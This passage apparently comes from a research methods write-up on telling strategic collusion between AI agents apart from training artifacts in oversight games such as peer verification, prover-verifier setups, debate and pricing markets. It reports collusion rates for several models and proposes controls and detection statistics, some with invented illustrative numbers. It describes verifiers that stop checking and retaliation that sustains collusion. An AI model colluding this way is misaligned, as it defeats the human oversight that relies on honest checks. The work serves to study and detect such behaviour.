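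Reflections and plans are easy to edit even if the model is closed, because the experimenter's program stores them and adds them to the next prompt. The reasoning a model produces just before it acts is harder to edit, because the experimenter must stop the model, change its partial reasoning and let it continue, which some providers don't allow.

### A debater's private reasoning

Debaters write their speeches to persuade the judge, so a speech is a poor guide to what a debater expects from its opponent. The reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent can see is better evidence. No published debate research seems to have sorted the statements about the opponent in this reasoning and then tested whether they affect the next speech.

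Such an analysis would need a stricter definition of a suspicious statement than the peer-verification game does. "Bob will attack my third step, so I should defend it" is ordinary competition, because a good debater is supposed to anticipate its opponent. A suspicious statement would link the prediction to restraint, such as "if I ignore Bob's error, he will ignore mine".

Suppose Alice writes this before a speech in which she doesn't point out an error. The experimenter could delete the sentence, resample the speech many times and count how often she points out the error. As a control, the experimenter would delete an equally long remark about the question. Alice may also not mention the error because she thinks the judge won't understand it, so it would be useful to edit her statements about the judge in a separate set of samples.

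The experimenter should also check how the debaters were trained. If the reward for winning is used to train the private reasoning as well as the speech, training can favor any reasoning that precedes a win, even if it doesn't describe why the debater chose its arguments. A reward that directly penalizes talk of cooperation would be worse, because a transcript with no such talk could then mean only that the debaters had learned not to mention it. Saving private reasoning from several points in training would show whether the debaters stopped mentioning restraint before they stopped showing it.

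## Comparing model sizes and families

Besides studying one pair of agents closely, an experimenter can run the same oversight game with several models and compare how often each colludes. Working out how a partner will act, known as opponent modelling, takes skill, so if only the stronger models collude, they may be doing it this way. If small models and simple learning programs also collude, collusion presumably doesn't require that skill, which suggests it is a training artifact.

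Both inferences are weak. Simple agents can do part of what strategic collusion requires. LOLA's tit-for-tat players consist of five numbers, and in Tran and Yu's market a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to match a rival's price cut in full. Stronger models also differ from weaker ones in ways other than opponent modelling. They solve more tasks, and may learn faster from feedback or follow rules more strictly.

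### Ten models in the peer-verification game

Luo and colleagues scored the runs that Shi, Zhang and Yang published for ten models, using the same ten task sequences for each model. Every collusion rate below is therefore based on 100 episodes.

| Model | Weights | Collusion rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 82% | 91.5% |
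| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 14% | 86.0% |

Collusion does not consistently increase with capability. The correlation between the share of tasks a model solves and how often it colludes is about 0.46, but with ten models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve almost the same share of tasks, yet one colludes twice as often as the other.

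Nor can anyone order the models by size, because the developers of the six closed models haven't published their parameter counts. Among the three models with a size in their name, the largest colludes least. The two Qwen models have the same size and the same task success, but their collusion rates are 15 points apart. (When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B themselves, they got 65%, so some of that gap could be noise.)

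The collusion rate mostly reflects how early a pair starts colluding. In Luo and colleagues' runs of Qwen3.6-27B, an agent that had been rewarded for an unsupported acceptance accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time. If the newer Qwen model behaves similarly, the 15-point gap means its pairs started colluding about one and a half episodes sooner.

The models that Cahyono tested also needed different amounts of feedback. Before their first mutual acceptance, the two agents in a pair made a combined average of 2.1 rejections for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 5.5 for GPT-6-Luna and 8.3 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These averages include only pairs that went on to collude. A model that accepts sooner may learn faster from feedback or give less weight to the rule, and neither explanation requires it to predict what its partner will do.

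### Competent partners make checking look pointless

The main confound is the partner's accuracy. Under the payoffs derived earlier, the average advantage of accepting without the log rises from 2 points when the partner's work is correct with probability $p = 0.6$ to 8 points when $p = 0.9$. A more capable model playing against a copy of itself also has a more capable partner, so it has more reason to accept.

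A very simple learner shows the effect. Suppose each agent rejects until the feedback has called two of its rejections wrong, and accepts from then on. It has no model of its partner at all. After $n$ episodes, the probability that it has switched is

$$1 - (1-p)^n - np\,(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

If the two agents' errors are independent, the probability that both have switched is the square of the probability that one has. Averaged over ten episodes, the collusion rate is 59% at $p = 0.6$ and 76% at $p = 0.9$. An experimenter who compared a weak model with a strong one would find more collusion in the strong one, even though both follow the same rule.

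A learner that compares average rewards would change more abruptly, because accepting earns more than rejecting only when $p$ is above 0.5. If the smallest model in a family solves 40% of the tasks and the largest solves 90%, collusion would appear at some size in between. On a chart, this would look like a strategic ability emerging with scale.

But this confound explains little of the spread among the ten models, which all solve between 82% and 91.5% of their tasks. Over that range, the simple learner's collusion rate rises only from 72% to 77%, while the models' observed rates differ by up to 71 points. Gemma 4 31B has slightly more to gain from accepting than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which colludes six times as often. Something else must differ between the models, and training is an obvious candidate. PROVE lowered Qwen3.6-27B's collusion rate to 1% without changing its size or detectably changing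 its task success.

### Planting errors to equalise the partners

To remove the confound, the experimenter can give every model a partner of the same accuracy. If a model solves a share $s$ of its tasks and the target is $p$, the experimenter replaces each correct answer with a wrong one with probability

$$1 - \frac{p}{s}.$$

For a target accuracy of 70%, this means planting errors in 22% of the correct answers from a model that solves 90% of the problems, and in 7% of those from a model that solves 75%. Planting errors can't raise a model's accuracy, so the target can't be higher than the weakest model's original accuracy.

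Cahyono's test with the lifted message limit used only faulty work, but this control needs a fixed mixture of correct and faulty work from the first episode. The experimenter also has to change the tool log and the working agent's record to match. Otherwise the agent would have a record of a correct answer but receive feedback that it was wrong, and might stop relying on the feedback.

Stronger reviewers may notice some of the planted errors in their partner's messages. If they accept only work that looks sound, the work they accept will be correct more than 70% of the time. The experimenter should therefore record, for each model, how often accepted work was correct, as well as the overall rate.

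Another useful test is to run the game at $p = 0.5$, where accepting and rejecting earn the same on average. If some models still collude more than others, the difference can't come from the average reward. The models that collude more may be more lenient about the rule, or they may be reacting to a few early rewards.

Even with equal accuracy, the standard game doesn't test strategy, because accepting is still worthwhile at any $p$ above one half, whatever the partner does. The alternative reward from the section on payoffs, which deducts points for accepting without the log, solves both problems. Its payoffs don't depend on whether the work is correct, so a more competent partner gives an agent no extra reason to accept, as long as the feedback doesn't mention correctness either.

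### Sellers of unequal size

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired language models of different sizes in a simulated market. The sellers were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 32 and 14 billion parameters. They couldn't send messages, but they saw each other's past prices. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. A run ended once the two sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

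| Sellers | Runs | Average price | Above competitive price | Rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B and 32B | 10 | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 32B and 14B | 10 | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

Replacing one of the two large sellers with a smaller one barely lowered the price, but the pair took about 358 rounds to settle instead of about 95. These counts leave out the 100 rounds of stable prices that the rule requires.

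Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that anchors the price and the smaller one as a follower. They base this on the sellers' written reasons and on one representative run. In the first 344 rounds of that run, the larger model changed its price 48 times and the smaller one 83 times. The smaller model then settled near 1.80, and the larger one charged 1.75 to win more customers. Those prices would also fit a simpler explanation, in which one seller stops experimenting early and the other slowly adjusts to it.

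The experiment didn't pair two 14B sellers. If such a pair also reached 1.78, the smaller model would be capable of whatever keeps prices high. If the pair priced competitively, the larger model would be contributing an ability the smaller one lacks, but that could be skill at finding profitable prices or at predicting a rival. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments don't identify how the models collude.

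They also ran five markets with two copies of GPT-5-mini, which they consider more capable. The sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price, but this is poor evidence that stronger models collude more skilfully. Their average price of 2.31 was well above the monopoly price, so both could have earned more by charging less. When the prompt told them to care only about current profit, they charged 1.05, far below the competitive price and barely above their cost of 1, which suggests that the model takes either instruction too far.

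Repeating the payoff control at both sizes would be a better comparison. Two 32B sellers told to ignore future profit charged 1.47, the competitive price. If two 14B sellers kept their prices high under the same instruction, the threat of a price war couldn't be sustaining those prices, and the two sizes would be colluding for different reasons.

### A training effect at two sizes

Artifacts can also vary with model size. In Chae and colleagues' self-play experiments, entropy collapsed at different rates in the 3B and 7B models. At both sizes, entropy stayed higher when the model wrote tasks than when it solved them.

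The rate also changed within the 3B model when the proposer role received no updates. Size and training setup both affect the speed of an ordinary training process, so a difference between two sizes is no sign of strategy. Chae and colleagues froze the proposer only at 3B, so their curves don't show whether freezing it would affect the larger model in the same way. They also caution that two sizes in one framework may not be representative.

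### Size as a stand-in for opponent modelling

The test assumes that larger models are better at modelling others. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* offers some support for this, citing evidence that models' internal representations of other people's beliefs become more reliable with size and with instruction tuning.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that models need more than size to predict where a character will look for an object that someone else has moved. In the Olmo2 family, accuracy improved late in training for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but not for the smallest model. Models from the Pythia family, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size. Even the better models relied on surface cues such as the word "thinks",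 which made them more likely to attribute a false belief to a character who had watched the object being moved.

Results from live games are even less orderly. *Beyond Successful Play* had models play 50 rounds of hide-and-seek against a program that models how its opponent learns. Models won or lost one point per round. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters lost 4.9 points per match as the seeker and 11.1 as the hider, while the 72-billion version lost 13.0 and 16.1. By these scores, an experimenter who used size as a measure of opponent modelling would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this game.

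A small model may also have more of this ability than its size suggests. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* studied the same 14B model that acts as the seller in the unequal pair. In the paper's case study, the model's estimate of its opponent improved as it reasoned.

### Measuring opponent modelling directly

A cleaner design would compare several sizes of model from one family, all trained similarly and paired with equally accurate partners. It would then predict how much each model colludes from a separate measure of its opponent modelling, rather than from its size.

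*Beyond Successful Play* offers a suitable measurement. The model reads the record of a game against a program with known rules and estimates the probability of the program's next move. Every model reads the same records, so its own play doesn't affect the score. The experimenter can compare its squared error with that of always guessing one half:

$$O = 1 - \frac{\text{model's mean squared error}}{\text{mean squared error of guessing } 0.5}.$$

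A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that only matches the constant guess scores 0. *Beyond Successful Play* reports errors for Qwen2.5-7B that give a score of $1 - 0.0812/0.0587 = -0.38$ before the researchers trained the model to predict opponents and 0.83 afterwards.

This training makes a stronger experiment possible, because it changes opponent modelling without changing the model's size. An invented result might look like this, with the reward that makes accepting costly:

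| Model | Prediction score | Collusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.1 | 20% |
| 8B, trained to predict opponents | 0.6 | 55% |
| 32B | 0.3 | 35% |
| 32B, trained to predict opponents | 0.6 | 57% |

Here collusion rises with the prediction score, and models of the two sizes collude about equally often once their scores match. That would be good evidence that opponent modelling contributes to the collusion. If the trained 8B model still colluded in 20% of episodes, its collusion would probably have another cause.

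Any extra training might make a model less careful about rules. A control group should therefore get the same amount of training on a similar forecasting task without an opponent, such as predicting the next result of a biased coin. If collusion rises just as much in that group, better opponent modelling isn't the reason.

The experimenter also has to check that the skill carries over to the oversight game. The score of 0.83 comes from prompts that described the opponent's type and settings. In a later test on new games, the trained model's error was about four times as large without that description. Leaving the description out of half the training examples cut that error by about a third. Nobody supplies such a description in an oversight game, so the experimenter should measure the score without one and also ask each model to forecast its actual partner's verdicts.

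Asking a model for its forecast may underestimate what it has computed, since the probes of Sobotka and colleagues outperformed the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. With open weights, the experimenter can also compute the score from a probe. Neither the answer-based score nor the probe-based score shows that the model acts on its forecast.

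## Combining the tests in one experiment

The pricing programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained show why one test can't settle the cause. As described earlier, a forced one-round price cut usually lost money, although a longer plan would have paid. When the researchers calculated the best plan against each frozen partner, they found that at least one seller could have earned more in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. An experimenter would have called nearly all of these pairs strategic after running only the forced cut, but stuck after running only the calculation.

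Most tests can rule out one cause but leave two standing, so an experimenter needs tests that leave different ones.

### Predictions for each test

The table assumes that the check has already failed. A dagger (†) marks results that at least two causes share.

| Test | Optimization artifact | In-context adaptation | Strategic collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a different learning algorithm | Pattern disappears, unless the reward is flawed | Pattern still forms during play † | Pattern still forms if the new learner is competent † |
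| Make retaliation impossible | No change † | No change † | Pattern ends |
| Force one deviation | No response, or the same response to a harmless disturbance | Response only to the agent's own reward | Costly response to the deviator, then a return |
| Train a fresh opponent | Earns more if the pair was stuck | Earns no more if feedback already led to the best reply † | Earns no more if the threat is strong enough † |
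| Swap in another partner | Pattern stays, unless it fits only one partner † | Pattern stays in the agent that remembers † | Pattern weakens, unless the agent expects the same of anyone |
| Wipe both memories | No change | Pattern ends until feedback rebuilds it † | Pattern ends until the agents rebuild their expectations † |
| Tell an agent that its partner's choices are fixed | No change † | No change † | Pattern weakens |
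| Remove the partner direction from the activations | No change † | Little change † | Pattern weakens |
| Delete written predictions about the partner | No change † | No change † | Pattern weakens |
| Compare model sizes | Any trend † | Any trend † | Any trend † |

The forced deviation is the only test in which each cause should produce a different result. Its results are easy to misread, because pricing programs also start price wars after a harmless price rise.

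A memory wipe works well with a notice that the partner's choices are fixed. If neither changes the pattern, the most likely cause is a training artifact. If the wipe ends the pattern and the notice has no effect, adaptation fits best. If both have an effect, strategic collusion fits best. If the pattern survives the wipe but weakens after the notice, this suggests that training has put an expectation about partners into the weights.

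### Pairs with a known cause

A test may miss strategic collusion because it is too weak. The experimenter can check this by running every test on pairs of models whose apparent collusion has a known cause.

The experimenter should instruct some pairs to collude and must confirm that they did. If the tests don't identify these pairs as strategic, a negative result on the real pair means little. Other agents should get equally secret instructions that involve no partner, because a probe may detect the instructions rather than the collusion, as the NARCBench results suggested.

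A scripted colluder avoids this problem. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hand-wrote two punishment rules in the same kind of table that their programs learn. When a scripted rival undercut for five rounds, one rule punished it for those five rounds and then stopped, while the other punished it forever. The tables can evidently represent a threat of punishment, so their format doesn't explain why the learned programs lacked a working one.

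The experimenter also needs pairs that cannot model each other. These agents would see only their own task and reward, not their partner's name or history, and would get a new partner for every task. If they stop checking too, training can produce the pattern without opponent modelling. This outcome is realistic, as *The Illusion of Collusion* showed with simple learners. Language models are harder to blind because their training data includes a lot about how authors and reviewers behave, which lets them predict what a typical partner will do. A small network trained from scratch would be a stricter control, though less similar to the real pair.

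For in-context adaptation, the control is an agent with fixed weights that receives real feedback while its partner's choices come from an old recording.

### A verifier that accepts almost everything

*Every number in this example is invented and illustrative.*

A prover and a verifier, both language models, work through runs of ten maths problems and remember the earlier problems in each run. The prover writes an answer with a proof and earns 1 point if the verifier accepts it. The verifier earns 1 point if its verdict matches an answer key. The prover also rates how clear each of the verifier's reviews is, and a good rating earns the verifier another 0.5 points.

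The designers added the ratings to make reviews readable, but the ratings also make retaliation possible. The verifier would lose 1.5 points from three bad ratings, more than the 1 point it earns by catching an error. Before training, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It now accepts 92% of wrong answers and 97% of all answers.

The experimenter first confirms that the check has failed. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a "sneaky" model to write convincing proofs of wrong answers, giving it the right answer so that it knows what to avoid. The verifier accepts 90% of such proofs. All three causes predict this, so it doesn't change their probabilities. (A low figure would not have shown that the verifier is safe. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a limit on false acceptance that holds for every prover from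 an average over tasks, and one sneaky prover can't establish the former.)

Next, the experimenter assigns a starting probability to each cause of the current pattern: 60% for an artifact, 20% for adaptation and 20% for strategic collusion. After each result $E$, Bayes' rule updates the probability of cause $i$:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

The likelihood $P(E \mid H_i)$ is the probability of the result $E$ if the cause is $i$. The experimenter estimates it from the pairs with known causes. For example, if 7 of 10 instructed pairs react to a notice, the likelihood of a reaction under strategic collusion is about 0.7.

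The tests run from cheap to expensive:

1. **Saved logs.** The verifier accepts 90% of wrong answers on the first problem of a run, before any feedback. The likelihoods are 0.8 for an artifact, 0.05 for adaptation and 0.5 for strategy. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.48, 0.01 and 0.10, which add up to 0.59. The artifact's new probability is $0.48/0.59$, or 81%.
2. **A notice.** The verifier reads that someone fixed all the ratings before the run. It now accepts 30% of wrong answers instead of 92%. An equally long notice about how the program stores the ratings leaves the figure at 91%.
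3. **A forced rejection.** The experimenter makes the verifier reject one wrong answer. The prover gives bad ratings on the next three problems and then good ones again. If a message blames a technical fault for the rejection, the ratings stay good.
4. **A fresh verifier.** The experimenter freezes the prover and trains a new verifier against it, which earns no more than the old one.

| Test (all numbers illustrative) | Likelihood: artifact / adaptation / strategy | Probability afterwards: artifact / adaptation / strategy |
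|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60% / 20% / 20% |
| Saved logs | 0.8 / 0.05 / 0.5 | 81% / 2% / 17% |
| Notice | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.7 | 40% / 1% / 59% |
| Forced rejection | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 10% / 0.4% / 89% |
| Fresh verifier | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.6 | 5% / 0.4% / 94% |

The fresh verifier took more resources than everything else combined and changed the probability of strategic collusion by only five percentage points. An experimenter who didn't need that extra certainty could have stopped after the forced rejection.

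The final 94% is less certain than it looks. Suppose the 0.1 for an artifact in the notice test came from 10 blind pairs, one of which reacted. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be 0.4. An artifact would then still be the more likely explanation after the notice test, by 73% to 27%, and the final probability of strategy would be 81%. More control pairs might be a better use of the money than another test.

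Combining the tests also risks counting the same evidence twice. A memory wipe would mostly repeat the evidence from the logs, because the first problem of a run already involves no memory. Removing the partner direction from the verifier's activations would provide evidence that overlaps with the evidence from the notice. The likelihood of each new result should therefore be conditional on the earlier results.

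### When the cause changes during training

The 94% is the probability that strategy sustains the pattern now, but something else may have created it. To find out, the experimenter repeats the notice test on versions of the verifier saved during training, each paired with the prover saved at the same point.

| Training completed (all numbers illustrative) | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted after the notice |
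|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 88% | 87% |
| 60% | 90% | 62% |
| 100% | 92% | 30% |

By 30% of the way through training, the verifier had already stopped checking, and the notice about the ratings made almost no difference, as we would expect from a training artifact. The notice's effect grew steadily after that. Training created the pattern without strategy, but the verifier's expectation of bad ratings now sustains most of it.

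To confirm this, the experimenter can resume training from the 30% point in two branches. One keeps the ratings, and the other gives every review the same rating. If the verifier again learns to reject wrong answers only in the branch with equal ratings, then the threat kept it from recovering.

The mixed verdict also means that one remedy probably isn't enough. Fixing the ratings would remove most of the problem at once. But even after the notice, the trained verifier accepts 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers than it did before training, so it probably still has a habit that needs retraining.

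Cahyono similarly separates the start of a pattern from its persistence. In the peer-verification game, Cahyono considers it a reasonable adaptation for agents to start colluding when they face a rule they can't follow. The problem, in Cahyono's view, is that they continue after the reward stops. They seem to continue because of a belief about evidence rather than a model of their partner.

### Comparing each history with itself

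The likelihoods depend on the quality of the measurements. In Cahyono's experiments, each saved history serves as its own control, so the history is the unit to count. Episodes within one history also resemble each other. After losing the past chat, for example, Gemini pairs colluded in 45% of episodes overall. But in 7 of the 15 histories they colluded in all episodes or all but one, and in 6 they never colluded. Treating the episodes as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the 45%.

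Luo and colleagues resample whole task sequences to compute confidence intervals, for the same reason. They also rerun the untrained model in every new setting. Its collusion rate over six episodes was 43.3% with the original rule and message limit, and between 40.0% and 51.7% when they changed one of these. Reusing the original baseline could have hidden or exaggerated an effect of several percentage points.

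An exact sign test is a simple way to compare two branches. The experimenter notes whether collusion rose, fell or stayed the same in each history, and drops the ties. If the intervention has no effect, rises and falls are equally likely. When all $n$ remaining histories move the same way, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

Six such histories give $p = 0.031$. Five give 0.062, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

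Histories that move in the opposite direction strongly affect the p-value. Cahyono reports a fall in 6 of 15 histories for DeepSeek after the audit message and for GPT-6-Luna after the unexplained penalty, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.51 respectively. These p-values imply that DeepSeek's other nine histories were ties, while three of GPT-6-Luna's rose.

Ties also mean that six histories are rarely enough. Suppose an intervention lowers collusion in 40% of histories and never raises it. The chance that collusion drops in at least six histories is about 60% with 15 histories and about 97% with 25.

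Many ties come from ceiling effects. When rates are as close to 100% as DeepSeek's, an intervention could weaken the tendency to accept without changing any verdicts. The experimenter can look for tasks with a baseline rate closer to 50%, or sample many verdicts from the same saved moment to detect smaller changes.

### Agents need a clean default

A memory wipe or a partner swap is informative only if fresh agents reliably behave differently from colluders, as they do in the peer-verification game. In Cahyono's two market pilots, including the pricing market described in the section on changing the partner, fresh agents had no such distinct default behavior, so persistence looked the same as inertia.

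The other pilot was an auction with five buyers and five sellers. Only one of five sessions was trading clearly above the competitive price when Cahyono split it into branches. Every branch then kept its last price for all ten remaining hours, even when the sellers had lost their memory, because they could still read prices in the public trade record and match them. Each seller had one lot to sell per hour and gained nothing by undercutting, so competition did not push the price back down.

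Even with a clean default, fresh agents can be the wrong comparison. Cahyono let GPT-6-Luna agents bid points for their partner's complete log. Fresh agents bid 10.8 points on average, colluders bid 7.2, and agents saved just before their first mutual acceptance bid 6.8. The lower bids came from the rewarded episodes before collusion, but comparing colluders only with fresh agents would have suggested that collusion made them care less about evidence. To measure the effect of collusion itself, an experiment should also include agents saved just before they began colluding.

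### Searching for an unknown group

In a game with more than two agents, the experimenter may not know which of them collude. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. Rose and colleagues treat this as a composite hypothesis, meaning that the alternative to "no collusion" includes many possibilities.

If only one group could be colluding and the probabilities were known, the best test would use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under collusion divided by their probability without it. No other test with the same false-alarm rate would detect the collusion more often. A uniformly most powerful test would have this advantage for every possible group and signal strength. Rose and colleagues know of no such test for an unknown colluding group and think there probably isn't one.

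They explain why with two extreme cases. In an illustrative example, a monitor scores an agent in 100 rounds, and honest scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent colludes in one round and its score jumps by 6, the highest score reveals the collusion, because the highest of 100 honest scores is usually around 2.5. The total also rises by 6, but that is less than its standard deviation of 10. If the agent instead colludes in every round and each score rises by 0.5, the total rises by 50, but the highest score rises by only 0.5. The best test depends on how often the agents collude and how visible the collusion is, which the experimenter doesn't know in advance.

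One option is to calculate a likelihood ratio for each possible group and take the highest. Another is to average the ratios:

$$\sum_G \pi(G)\,\frac{p_G(X)}{p_0(X)}.$$

Here $X$ is the data, $p_G$ is the probability of the data if group $G$ colludes, and $p_0$ is the probability if no model colludes. The weights $\pi(G)$ sum to 1. Neither option is best in every case, so Rose and colleagues compare detectors experimentally.

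### Looking at the data more than once

Runs with language models cost money, and an experimenter will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because someone who keeps adding data and checking will eventually see a value below 0.05 by chance. Rose and colleagues describe a running likelihood ratio that solves the problem. For independent observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, it is

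$$\Lambda_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{p_1(x_s)}{p_0(x_s)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities with and without collusion. The experimenter reports collusion once $\Lambda_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 5%. If there is no collusion, the expected next value of the ratio equals its current value. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the ratio ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$, however often the experimenter looks. The price is that detecting real collusion generally takes more data than a test with a fixed sample size would need.

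In the prover-verifier example, suppose for illustration that bad ratings follow a forced rejection 60% of the time under collusion and 20% of the time without it. Each trial with bad ratings multiplies the ratio by 3, and each trial without them multiplies it by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. If bad ratings appear in all of the first five trials except the third, the ratio after each trial is 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5, and the experimenter can stop after the fifth.

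This guarantee depends on the 20% rate. If honest provers give bad ratings 35% of the time, the average multiplier without collusion is $0.35 \times 3 + 0.65 \times 0.5 \approx 1.4$, so the ratio grows on average even when no one is colluding. The experimenter should first measure the rate in control pairs and use a cautious upper estimate. If the group is unknown, averaging the ratios keeps the guarantee as long as $p_0$ is correct and the weights don't change, but taking the highest ratio does not.

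A test that produces only a p-value can also join the running total. Rose and colleagues recommend converting each value with

$$F(p) = \frac{1 - p + p\ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}$$

and multiplying the results. A sign test with $p = 0.031$ becomes a factor of about 2.3, so it would take four separate batches of histories with that result to pass 20. In their final recipe, the researchers put the detector's score directly into this formula. That isn't valid in general, because a p-value is small when the evidence is strong, whereas their scores are large. The experimenter first has to turn each score into a p-value by comparing it with scores from honest runs.
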